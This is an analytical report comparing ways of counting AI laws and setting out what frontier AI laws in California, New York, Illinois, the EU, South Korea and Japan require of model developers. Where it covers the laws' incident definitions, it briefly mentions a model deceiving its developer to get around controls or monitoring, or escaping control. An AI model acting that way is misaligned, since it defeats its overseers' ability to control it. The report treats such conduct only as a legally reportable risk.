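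Counts of laws can also understate regulation, as they do for China. Stanford HAI lists a single Chinese AI law for the whole decade. But *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes binding Chinese rules on synthetic media from 2022 and on generative AI from 2023, with duties on training data, security assessment and labelling. Regulators issued these rules themselves, so a count of bills passed captures little of this. China still had no general AI law in August 2026. The rules partly concern control of content, and China is not a model for how a democracy would regulate, but the case is still a useful check on the counting method.

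### Bills and laws in the American states

The American states have by far the highest counts. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, from a firm that follows state legislatures, counts under 200 AI bills introduced in 2023, over 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. Stanford HAI counts only state laws whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", and found fewer than 10 in 2020 and 150 in 2025. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) cites a count of 159 for 2025 by New York University's Center on Technology Policy. Roughly one in eight of the bills introduced in 2025 therefore became law that year.

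The two counts of enacted laws are close, which suggests that the scale is right. Stanford HAI says its phrase search probably misses some relevant laws, since a law can regulate automated decisions without using the searched phrase. The tally also combines laws that restrict companies with laws that restrict governments. Stanford HAI's highlighted state actions of 2025 include Montana's Right to Compute Act, which limits the state's power to restrict the use of computing.

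The IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance, uses much stricter criteria. Its *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) leaves out laws that apply only to government, laws that set up task forces, and laws for a single sector such as employment. As of 3 March 2026, it lists eight signed laws in five states. The IAPP marks only two of them, California's S.B. 53 and New York's frontier law, as having provisions specifically for foundation, frontier or general-purpose models. Another tracker counts 150 state AI laws in a single year, but both counts are correct under the rules each tracker uses.

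Much of the legislative effort tracked in the same IAPP chart does not become law. Of its 55 active entries in March, thirteen, in ten states, had provisions specifically for such models. By July, according to Brennen, only Illinois was close to enacting a frontier safety law. Connecticut had enacted only one narrow part of the California and New York approach, whistleblower protection for developers' employees.

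Meanwhile, the total number of AI laws states had enacted by 1 July fell from 121 in 2025 to 109 in 2026, and the number of states that had passed at least one fell from 39 to 29. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have discouraged some states, but found no simple pattern to support this. About 61% of states under full Republican control had passed AI laws, compared with about 69% of those under full Democratic control, and the states with the most federal broadband money at risk did not clearly hold back. Ten of the states without a new law were still in session, so the gap with 2025 could narrow.

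The pressure may have had more effect on what the laws cover. Trump's December order exempted child safety and data centres from its attack on state rules, and states legislated in both areas, enacting 14 laws on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, and 28 on data centres. Both areas would probably have attracted attention anyway, as Brennen says. States also passed at least six laws on health insurers' use of AI, and IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) found that broad, cross-sector bills had become rarer while bills on particular harms multiplied. Brennen describes a near-total collapse of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, with Colorado cutting back its 2024 law. A law that cuts back an earlier one will normally still add one to the count.

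### Inventories

Inventories list each government's AI laws and policies but do not total them. The largest, the OECD's AI Policy Navigator, had profiles of 89 states when Schwab and colleagues used it as a starting point for their own search. They write that databases like this often record which policies exist and what stage they have reached, but not which duties they impose, on whom, or with what legal force. IAPP's *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* (2026), compiled by Simpson, Denney and colleagues, is a similar inventory of 29 jurisdictions, including the EU and China. It includes national strategies, ethics policies and voluntary guidelines alongside legislation, but its compilers say that it does not cover every initiative even in those jurisdictions.

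Including soft law improves on the G20 count, because many governments use little else. It also makes totals meaningless, since a ministry's ethics principles and the EU AI Act would each count as one item, so an inventory is useful only once someone interprets it. In a February 2026 commentary on the IAPP tracker, Simpson calls the passage of the AI Act a high-water mark for comprehensive AI legislation and sees a more recent trend towards tempering limits on AI for the sake of competition. None of the counts can supply such a judgement about direction, but Simpson's concerns AI law as a whole and does not separate the duties on model developers from the rest.

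### Twenty middle powers, provision by provision

Schwab and colleagues counted provisions, normally single sections of a document, instead of whole laws. For each provision, they recorded what it requires, who must comply, at what point in a model's life it applies, and whether the document has the force of law. Counting provisions is slower, but it at least lets researchers distinguish a duty on a model developer from a duty on a bank that uses the model.

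The sample covers Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the EU. The researchers chose them partly for regional spread and partly for the languages they could read, and warn against generalising to other countries.

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' publications. They included a document if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised sub-class such as generative AI, or if its provisions addressed a risk specific to such models. Loss of human control over a system and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons automatically counted as such risks. The researchers excluded defence and national-security documents, most voluntary company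 commitments and court rulings. The 101 documents that qualified include guidance, strategies and unenacted bills. The researchers used a Claude model to draft the coding for about four-fifths of the records. A researcher checked each one against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

The researchers looked for provisions in four areas, which follow a model from development to disaster:

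- **Systemic risk assessment:** a duty to assess risks to a whole sector or society, as opposed to one user or one decision.
- **Evaluation and verification:** a duty to test a model or system, or to check claims about it. The provision has to state what the tester measures.
- **Prohibitions and monitoring:** bans on particular uses, capabilities or outcomes, and any arrangements for noticing a breach.
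- **Serious incident reporting:** a duty to notify somebody after serious harm, such as a death or major disruption to critical infrastructure.

The most original part of Schwab and colleagues' method is how they treat missing rules. In an ordinary database, a blank can mean that a country has no rule or that nobody looked. They recorded a "confirmed absence" only after completing a fixed search and checking the result with an outside expert, and they used a separate label when they could not finish the search. South Africa, for example, is blank in all four areas because they searched and found nothing, and its government had withdrawn a draft policy in April.

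The data include 205 confirmed absences alongside 382 provisions. Twenty jurisdictions and four areas make only 80 combinations, or slightly more with the few sub-national governments in the data, so most of the 205 must refer to individual documents that lack a given kind of rule. The absences for whole jurisdictions are more informative. For instance, ten of the twenty have no incident-reporting duty of their own, although EU law imposes one in France and Germany.

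Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22%) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, together more than half. The UK has 12, South Korea 8 and India 1. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

The 22% figure has some of the usual defects of a count. The researchers normally made one record per section, so a duty spread over three sections counts three times. The denominator also includes non-binding guidance and unpassed bills, so the percentage would fall if Britain published another guide, even if no duty became weaker. The findings about which duties exist and whom they bind are more reliable.

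The paper's abstract and results section disagree about evaluation. According to the abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. The results section lists 136 evaluation provisions, six of them in binding law, and says that two of those six, Article 55 of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI law, apply to the company that built the model. The rest of the paper mostly supports the results section, repeatedly describing South Korea as the only country in the sample that chose to legislate binding duties on general-purpose AI providers. The abstract's claim is therefore too strong as written, although how much Article 30 requires depends on its wording.

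Whichever version is right, governments are very willing to recommend tests but very reluctant to require them. Of the 136 provisions, 90 allow or prescribe self-assessment and 30 provide for an independent third party. Another 23 set up institutes, sandboxes or standards programmes without requiring any evaluation. Most of the 136 do not specify a passing score for models.

Risk assessment follows a similar pattern. Sixteen jurisdictions have at least one provision on it, but 46% of these provisions assign the assessment to a public authority, which carries it out from outside, after a model's release. Fewer than a quarter of all assessment provisions require anyone to send the result to a named authority. Only the EU and South Korea have binding assessment duties that are in force, cover the whole economy and apply to model providers.

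Bans are more common. Of the 127 in the sample, 90 target a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. The distinction between uses and capabilities matters for frontier developers because a government can test for a dangerous capability before release but usually discovers a forbidden use only afterwards. None of the bans sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect, and 56% do not specify how to detect a breach.

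Incident reporting is the thinnest area, with 27 provisions. Only three give both a deadline and a penalty for missing it. Two of these are in EU law, and the third is a Brazilian resolution about AI in the courts. Outside the EU, no model provider in these jurisdictions has a binding duty in force to report serious AI incidents. (California, which is outside the sample, has enacted one.)

Leicht advises countries without a frontier developer to stop trying to regulate how others build models. Schwab and colleagues observe that most of these countries have already stopped, and that their rules apply mainly to government buyers, online platforms, banks and other users of AI. The researchers do not call this a failure, because a government may have chosen to regulate use for its own reasons.

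The method's categories derive partly from the EU AI Act, so the EU was likely to look the most complete. The method also records legal texts, which can be a poor guide to behaviour. None of Japan's 25 provisions in the data is binding, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". If so, a study of texts will understate the Japanese government's control over companies, perhaps by a lot.

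### Scoring whole systems

In another August 2026 paper, Prabhakar and colleagues propose a framework for judging quality rather than counting, as Schwab and colleagues did. It covers China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the United States and the EU. An evaluator collects a government's laws, strategies, guidance and budgets as they stood on a fixed date and assesses them together against 25 criteria in five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, individual rights, and social and economic benefit. Each criterion has sub-criteria, which the evaluator scores from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully specified), citing the provision that justifies each score. Like Schwab and colleagues, they distinguish a rule that does not exist from one whose existence could not be confirmed or ruled out. The evaluator marks the second kind "not scorable" and leaves it out of the average.

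The paper sets out a scoring method but does not yet give complete scores for the eight systems. It illustrates only one sub-criterion, legal force, on which the AI laws of the EU and South Korea would each get 5 and Singapore's voluntary framework would get 2. The paper scores detail separately from legal force because Singapore's guidance may well describe good practice more clearly than a vaguely worded statute does.

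If someone does fill in the scores, the total will depend little on rules for frontier developers. By default, each category is worth 20% of the total. The safety category has five criteria worth 4% each, and the sub-criterion on advanced and general-purpose systems shares its 4% with at least one other, so it is worth at most 2%. On a five-point scale, a government that moved from no rules for such systems to fully specified ones would gain no more than 0.08 points from that item, plus a little more from related items such as auditing.

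Averaging also lets strengths in one area hide weaknesses in another. A country with 1 for safety and 4 in every other category would score 3.4 overall, the same as a country with 5 for safety and 3 everywhere else. Prabhakar and colleagues recognize this and tell readers to start from the category results. They also let researchers studying advanced models change the weights if they declare the new weights beforehand and report the default result too.

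Their default scope is a bigger obstacle. It excludes sub-national law unless an evaluator says otherwise, so the American entry would leave out the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The United States would then appear to rely on executive orders and voluntary standards, which is a fair description of federal policy but omits the duties that developers face under state law.

### South Korea, counted three ways

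South Korea shows how much the choice of method matters. Stanford HAI counts 17 South Korean AI laws since 2016, the second most in the G20 after the United States. That number reflects how active the legislature has been on AI, but not what it wanted companies to do.

An inventory can identify an important law without showing whom it regulates. Simpson's commentary on the IAPP tracker reports that South Korea finalised its AI Framework Act in January 2025, and that the act strengthens transparency and safety requirements while supporting research, adoption and training. From this description, a reader can't tell whether the safety requirements apply to a frontier developer or to a hospital that buys its software.

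Schwab and colleagues found five Korean documents with 16 relevant provisions, eight of them binding. Of these documents, only the Framework Act and the decree that implements it have the force of law. So within the four areas, apparently only one of the 17 statutes in Stanford HAI's count imposes binding duties specific to general-purpose AI. The Act covers model developers, but it creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. The nearest Korean equivalent is a voluntary guideline for financial companies.

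Even a study of provisions can make two laws look more alike than they are. South Korea and the EU both attach duties to a training-compute threshold, but the Korean duties cover far fewer models because Korea's threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's upper threshold, and a model must also meet two other conditions.

Setting the two kinds of count side by side for four countries shows how weakly they are related:

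| Country | National AI laws, 2016–25 (Stanford HAI) | Provisions on GPAI (Schwab and colleagues) | Binding provisions | Binding duty on GPAI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 17 | 16 | 8 | Yes |
| Japan | 10 | 25 | 0 | No |
| United Kingdom | 6 | 44 | 12 | No |
| India | 1 | 20 | 1 | No |

The UK has the most provisions of the four and the largest number of binding ones. Its twelve binding provisions are all in two statutes, one on online safety and one on crime and policing, and none puts a duty on providers of GPAI models. South Korea has the fewest provisions but is the only one of the four that puts a duty on those providers.

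### What rising counts show about frontier developers

Rising counts show that legislators are willing to act on AI. American states enacted more than a hundred AI laws in the first half of 2026 while the White House was trying to stop them, and both parties took part. This is evidence against the strongest versions of the technopolar thesis. But like the state laws of 2024, most of these laws govern uses of AI, such as chatbots and deepfakes, so they are weak evidence about how states treat frontier developers.

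Together, Schwab and colleagues' study and Brennen's count identify only the EU, South Korea, California and New York as having enacted binding safety duties for developers of the most capable models by July 2026. None had done so in early 2024. Illinois was about to join them. Changes to this list are a better guide to the direction of frontier regulation than all the totals above.

Total counts of AI laws and frontier AI regulation do not move together. In the first half of 2026, states passed about a tenth fewer new AI laws than a year earlier, and fewer states passed any. During the same months, Illinois legislators passed a frontier bill that goes further than its predecessors in California and New York by requiring yearly outside audits. The federal count of AI regulations stood at 58 in 2025, the year the only federal reporting duty on frontier developers ended.

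A collapse in regulation wouldn't show up in the totals either. If California repealed S.B. 53, the repealing bill would almost certainly contain the words "artificial intelligence", so Stanford HAI's count for the state would rise by one.

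## Legal texts: what frontier AI laws require of developers

Illinois joined the EU, South Korea, California and New York in having a frontier AI law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed S.B. 315 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill is now Public Act 104-0538. Japan also has an AI law, the AI Promotion Act of 2025, but it imposes no enforceable duties on developers.

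The five binding laws require similar things of developers. They differ more in which companies they cover, how quickly a company must report an accident, and how they penalize violations. None of the three American laws itself forbids a company from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. California's vetoed S.B. 1047 and New York's law as the governor first signed it both included that prohibition.

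| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California S.B. 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois S.B. 315 | South Korea AI Basic Act | Japan AI Promotion Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | 10^26; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California | 10^26 plus two other conditions | None |
| Safety framework | Yes (Code) | Yes, public | Yes, public | Yes, public, from 2028 | Risk-management system | No |
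| Risk assessment | Test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks | Follow own framework; publish summaries | Same as California | Same as California | Identify, assess and reduce risks | No |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, by severity (Code) | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None | None |
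| Outside audit | Outside testing of models, with exceptions (Code) | Optional | Optional | Yearly, from 2028 | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, through a separate directive | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 30 million won (about $20,000) | None |

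### California's template

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) supplied most of the wording for legislation in New York and Illinois. It defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

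The law covers only catastrophic risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The law does not cover biased decisions or political manipulation.

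A large frontier developer has five main duties:

1. Write, publish and follow a safety framework. It has to describe how the company sets danger thresholds, chooses safeguards, protects model weights and uses outside assessors, among other things.
2. Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, summarising the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results.
3. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own internal use of its models, normally every three months.
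4. Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.
5. Give the employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

The summaries on internal use may be the most valuable, because a company can use a powerful model in-house for months before anyone outside sees it. Rules that apply only at release would not cover that period.

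Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties under S.B. 53 than large ones. They must publish a basic report with each model (with details such as contact information, release date, languages and intended uses), report incidents, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and leave their safety staff free to go to the authorities. The law's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that misses the incident deadline breaks the law but faces no fine under it. The attorney general might be able to use a more general statute. CSIS incorrectly describes S.B. 53 as covering only companies above the revenue threshold, although its fines do apply only to them.

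The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrower than it sounds, because three of its four categories require actual harm. If a thief copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft unless somebody was hurt or a catastrophe followed. Only the fourth category could give officials a warning before anyone is harmed. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

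Whistleblower protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Once a covered employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment anyway.

### What New York and Illinois added

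The final version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of California's text, including the thresholds and the definition of catastrophic risk. The largest change is that developers must report incidents sooner, within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. New York also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each risk, while California requires only a description of how the company approaches it.

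New York creates a new office inside its Department of Financial Services to run the law, and large developers share its running costs. The office can write regulations, including extra reporting requirements, so the duties could grow without another vote in the legislature. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The filing requirement somewhat resembles licensing, except that the Act states no grounds for refusing a properly completed statement, and the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

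The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* combines California's whistleblower rules, in a weaker form without the special burden of proof, with New York's 72-hour deadline and disclosure statement. It then adds a yearly outside audit, which works as follows:

- The company hires an auditor with relevant technical expertise. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result.
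- The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published.
- The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes material deviations, and assesses its internal controls.
- Within 30 days the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

The audit checks whether a company follows the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, including the rule that it follow its own framework. It doesn't test whether the model is safe, and a bad report doesn't block a release. Under the Act, the attorney general is entitled only to a redacted copy on request, whereas S.B. 1047 would have given California's attorney general the full report. Still, the audit lets an outsider compare a company's promises with its internal records.

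Lawyers disagree about whether the California, New York and Illinois laws amount to a single standard. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork, and Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls parts of New York's law a marked departure from California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the three laws substantially harmonised and describes them as a de facto national standard. The texts better support Davis Wright Tremaine's reading. One framework could satisfy all three states, and a company that meets the 72-hour deadline will nearly always meet the 15-day one. The requirements that remain separate are mostly filing, fees and the Illinois audit.

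### Europe, South Korea and Japan

The EU AI Act is much less detailed than the American laws but potentially has more force. Providers of models with systemic risk have four duties under Article 55: evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. CSIS notes that these duties are worded broadly, with the specifics left to the Code of Practice. Signatories of the Code write a safety framework, much as developers do in California, and must use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they can't find qualified experts. Companies objected that this went beyond the Act. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. A company that hasn't signed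 must report "without undue delay", the Act's own wording.

Signatories commit to go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, and the Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The American laws have no equivalent of either provision. The EU's list of reportable harms is also far longer. A single death, a violation of fundamental rights or serious damage to the environment can each be enough to require a report.

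South Korea's AI Basic Act (also translated as the AI Framework Act) requires developers of covered models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and to send the results to the science ministry. To be covered, a model must pass the compute threshold, use the most advanced technology, and be capable of seriously and widely affecting people's lives, safety or rights. Article 30, which Schwab and colleagues counted as a binding evaluation duty on developers, only tells companies developing "high-impact" AI to make an effort to get certified in advance. The maximum fine is around $20,000. For safety failures, companies can be fined only for disobeying an order to stop or correct the problem.

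Japan's AI Promotion Act asks businesses to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and then give guidance, but the Act has no penalties.

### What disappeared after S.B. 1047, and what came back

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was more ambitious than its successors. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It would also have barred them from releasing such a model. A court could have decided that a company hadn't been careful enough even if the company's own documents allowed what it did.

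The bill's best-known provision was the shutdown capability. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to be able to stop the training, the model, and every derivative under its control. The rule would not have applied to copies of an openly released model running on other people's machines, because the developer would not have controlled them. Operators of large computing clusters had to find out whether customers meant to train a covered model. Developers had to report the theft or escape of a model's weights if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

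Governor Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mostly to the bill's scope. He thought a test based on size and cost would miss dangerous smaller models and give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings and applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system. But he rejected the idea that California should wait for a catastrophe or leave the matter to the federal government.

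His objection that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger applies equally to S.B. 53, which he signed a year later. That law keeps the compute threshold, ignores how people use a model, and adds a revenue test. The legislature acknowledged in S.B. 53 that smaller developers' models might also pose catastrophic risks in future, and told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, though the department can only recommend changes. The main change between the two bills was in the duties they placed on developers, which suggests that these duties mattered more to the first bill's fate than the veto message implies. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch".

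New York similarly reduced its requirements, but after the governor had signed the bill. Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use* reproduces the version of RAISE that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. That version barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Hochul had signed on the understanding that legislators would revise the text. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 repealed the original article and replaced it with one modelled on California's. Her objection was fair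 for a phrase like "unreasonable risk", but legislators could have defined the phrase instead of removing the duty.

| | S.B. 1047 (vetoed 2024) | RAISE, first version (2025) | S.B. 53 (2025) | RAISE, final version (2026) | Illinois S.B. 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Duties on computing clusters | Yes | No | No | No | No |
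| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Usual incident deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum first penalty | 10% of training compute cost | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Maximum penalties fell steeply between the early bills and the final laws. According to Pillsbury (2024), S.B. 1047 would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. The bill covered newly trained models only if that cost exceeded $100 million, so the maximum for a first violation involving those models would always have been above $10 million, compared with $1 million under S.B. 53. The first version of New York's bill also allowed penalties of up to $10 million, according to Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026).

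S.B. 1047 included mandatory outside audits. CSIS recounts that legislators added an outside check to S.B. 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and that an early draft of RAISE also lost one after fierce opposition. Under both final laws, companies only have to disclose how far outsiders were involved. Illinois then enacted the audit requirement. CSIS had described a "lock-in effect", in which S.B. 53 became the benchmark and other bills moved towards it. Illinois is a partial exception because it used S.B. 53 as a base but made it stricter. None of the three laws revives the shutdown rule or the ban on unreasonably risky releases, and the loss of the ban matters more for safety.

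### Nine texts compared

The CSIS comparison covers nine texts: six state bills (S.B. 1047, S.B. 53, RAISE, Illinois S.B. 315 and pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts), the safety chapter of the EU's Code, the Seoul commitments, and a proposal by Anthropic. CSIS included the proposal because Anthropic wrote it for legislators while they were debating the main state bills. For each text, the comparison records which measures it contains, whom it binds, which models it covers, and which risks and harms count.

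All nine texts include duties to have a safety framework, publish it (often in redacted form), assess the model's risks, and reduce them. All but Anthropic's proposal include security measures, and all but RAISE and the Seoul commitments include whistleblower protection.

The texts disagree about scope in four ways:

- **Who has duties.** S.B. 1047 had the widest reach. Illinois and Michigan put some duties on outside evaluators, and the other state bills bind only developers.
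- **Which models.** The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the one in most of the state bills, while Michigan's bill uses spending instead: over $5 million in compute on the model, and over $100 million on all the developer's models in the previous year. This seems designed to catch cheap but capable models such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with a reported cost of only $6 million.
- **Which risks.** Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes by poorly supervised models are in every state bill. S.B. 53 added loss of control, and others followed. The EU also includes large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.
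- **How much harm.** Current American bills set the bar at more than 50 or 100 casualties or $1 billion. Europe's is far lower.

The nine texts were not all developed independently. Four come from legislatures that were copying one another, one is a company's proposal, and companies helped negotiate another. The same few companies lobbied everywhere. CSIS attributes the texts' agreement to overlap among the people involved. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, publicly supported S.B. 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code, and the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani worked on both the Code and the report that led to S.B. 53.

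Some of CSIS's details also differ from the final Illinois law. CSIS lists a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, but the enacted text sets 72 hours. CSIS also warns that outside evaluators could face penalties, but the Act's fines for audit failures apply to the developer.

### Two example companies

Suppose a company had $600 million in revenue last year and sells a model worldwide that it trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. It exceeds the American thresholds for both revenue and training compute, so it is a large frontier developer in all three states.

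California already requires the developer to follow a published framework, release risk summaries with each model, report on internal use, and tell the state about incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement. Illinois will require a disclosure statement from the same date, and a framework and yearly audit from 2028. In the EU, the developer has all four duties in Article 55 because its model is at 30 times the threshold for systemic risk. In South Korea, the model passes the compute test, but the developer has duties only if the model also meets the other two conditions.

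The possible fines differ more than the duties. A first violation would cost this company at most $1 million in any of the three states, or about 0.17% of its revenue. The EU could fine it up to 3% of its revenue ($18 million) or €15 million, whichever is higher at the time. S.B. 1047 would have allowed fines of up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one if the training run had cost $200 million.

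If the company's revenue were $400 million instead, it would have far fewer American duties for the same model. It would no longer need a framework, risk summaries or an Illinois audit. It would still have to publish the basic report and disclose incidents, but the penalties for failing to do so would not apply to it. Its duties in Europe would not change.

A smaller firm with $50 million in revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would have no duties under the three state laws, because its model is at 30% of the American threshold. That would be true even if its revenue were $50 billion. South Korea's safety duties wouldn't apply either. But the model is at three times the EU's threshold, so the AI Act presumes that it carries systemic risk. The firm can contest this, but if it fails, it has the same four duties as the larger company. The EU's maximum fine is the higher of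 two figures, which for this firm would be €15 million, roughly a third of its annual revenue.

The American result could change if the smaller firm had built on another company's model, because all three states count the original training run as well as later modifications. A firm that spent 3 × 10^25 operations fine-tuning an open model that had taken 8 × 10^25 to train would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and arguably become a frontier developer, although the wording leaves some doubt about whether another company's computation counts.

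### New constraints or existing practice

These laws codify existing practice, and the best evidence for this is the legislators' own findings. The California Legislature stated in S.B. 53 that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, and New York's legislators repeated the finding almost word for word. Both laws let a company meet the reporting duty with the "system card" or "model card" that large developers tend to publish anyway. Each company also chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards. CSIS describes state bills as moving towards disclosure and away from substantive obligations.

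The same finding in S.B. 53 also states that not every developer was reporting consistently or sufficiently, and outside assessments support this. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. In a separate rating by SaferAI, which assesses companies' risk management, the best company scored 34%. A rule copied from the most careful developers' practices can still be demanding for the others, though these ratings measure general safety practice, not compliance with any law.

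Several duties also go beyond what companies already did. Developers must report serious incidents and tell state officials about their assessments of risk from models they haven't released. In California and Illinois, they can't punish safety employees for contacting the attorney general. Once a developer has published a framework, breaking it is a violation. If the framework includes a promise to withhold models above a certain level of danger, as companies pledged in Seoul, the state can fine the developer for breaking that promise. None of the three laws imposes this limit on a developer whose framework leaves it out.

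This gives companies a reason to promise less. A vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one, and a company can weaken its framework at any time as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York requires detail and can write regulations, which may limit the vagueness. Having to justify changes publicly also provides some protection, but mainly against changes that would embarrass the company.

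The American laws do constrain developers, but mostly through procedural requirements. They will probably change little at a developer that already tests its models thoroughly and publishes the results, and more at one that doesn't. The EU's rules constrain developers more, because the Commission can take a model off the market and fines rise with the company's size.

The effect of the American laws also depends on whether officials can find out that a company has broken its own framework. In Illinois, auditors will check for this from 2028. California must rely mostly on employees, journalists and the company's own reports. New York has the same sources, but its frontier law does not protect whistleblowers.

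## Timelines: which rules were delayed, weakened, dropped or kept

California's vetoed S.B. 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act belong to a longer list of AI rules that democratic governments have dropped, delayed or cut back since 2024. The main cases, including attempts at pre-emption that failed, are these:

| Date | What happened | Type | Duties on frontier developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
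| Since July 2024 | UK government postpones its promised frontier bill | Delay | Yes |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes S.B. 1047 | Abandonment | Yes |
| January 2025 | Canada's AI bill lapses | Abandonment | In part |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | Repeal | Yes |
| July 2025 | US Senate rejects a moratorium on state AI laws | Attempted pre-emption | Yes |
| August 2025 | Colorado postpones its AI Act | Delay | Mainly rules on use |
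| December 2025 | Australia drops mandatory guardrails | Abandonment | In part |
| December 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws | Attempted pre-emption | Potentially |
| March 2026 | New York replaces the first RAISE Act | Narrowing | Yes |
| May 2026 | Colorado replaces its AI Act | Narrowing | Mainly rules on use |
| July 2026 | EU adopts the Digital Omnibus | Delay, some narrowing | Mainly rules on use |

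Eight of the eleven concerned frontier developers at least in part, but only one of those, the revocation of Executive Order 14110, ended a safety duty that already applied to them. The other seven stopped a proposal, changed a law before it took effect, or targeted state laws that survived. Governments seem to find it much easier to retreat from a rule before it starts to apply.

### Promises that never became law

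In the July 2024 King's Speech, which sets out the UK government's plans for legislation, the new Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. Ministers postponed the bill in 2025 but did not abandon it, and the UK still had no such law in July 2026.

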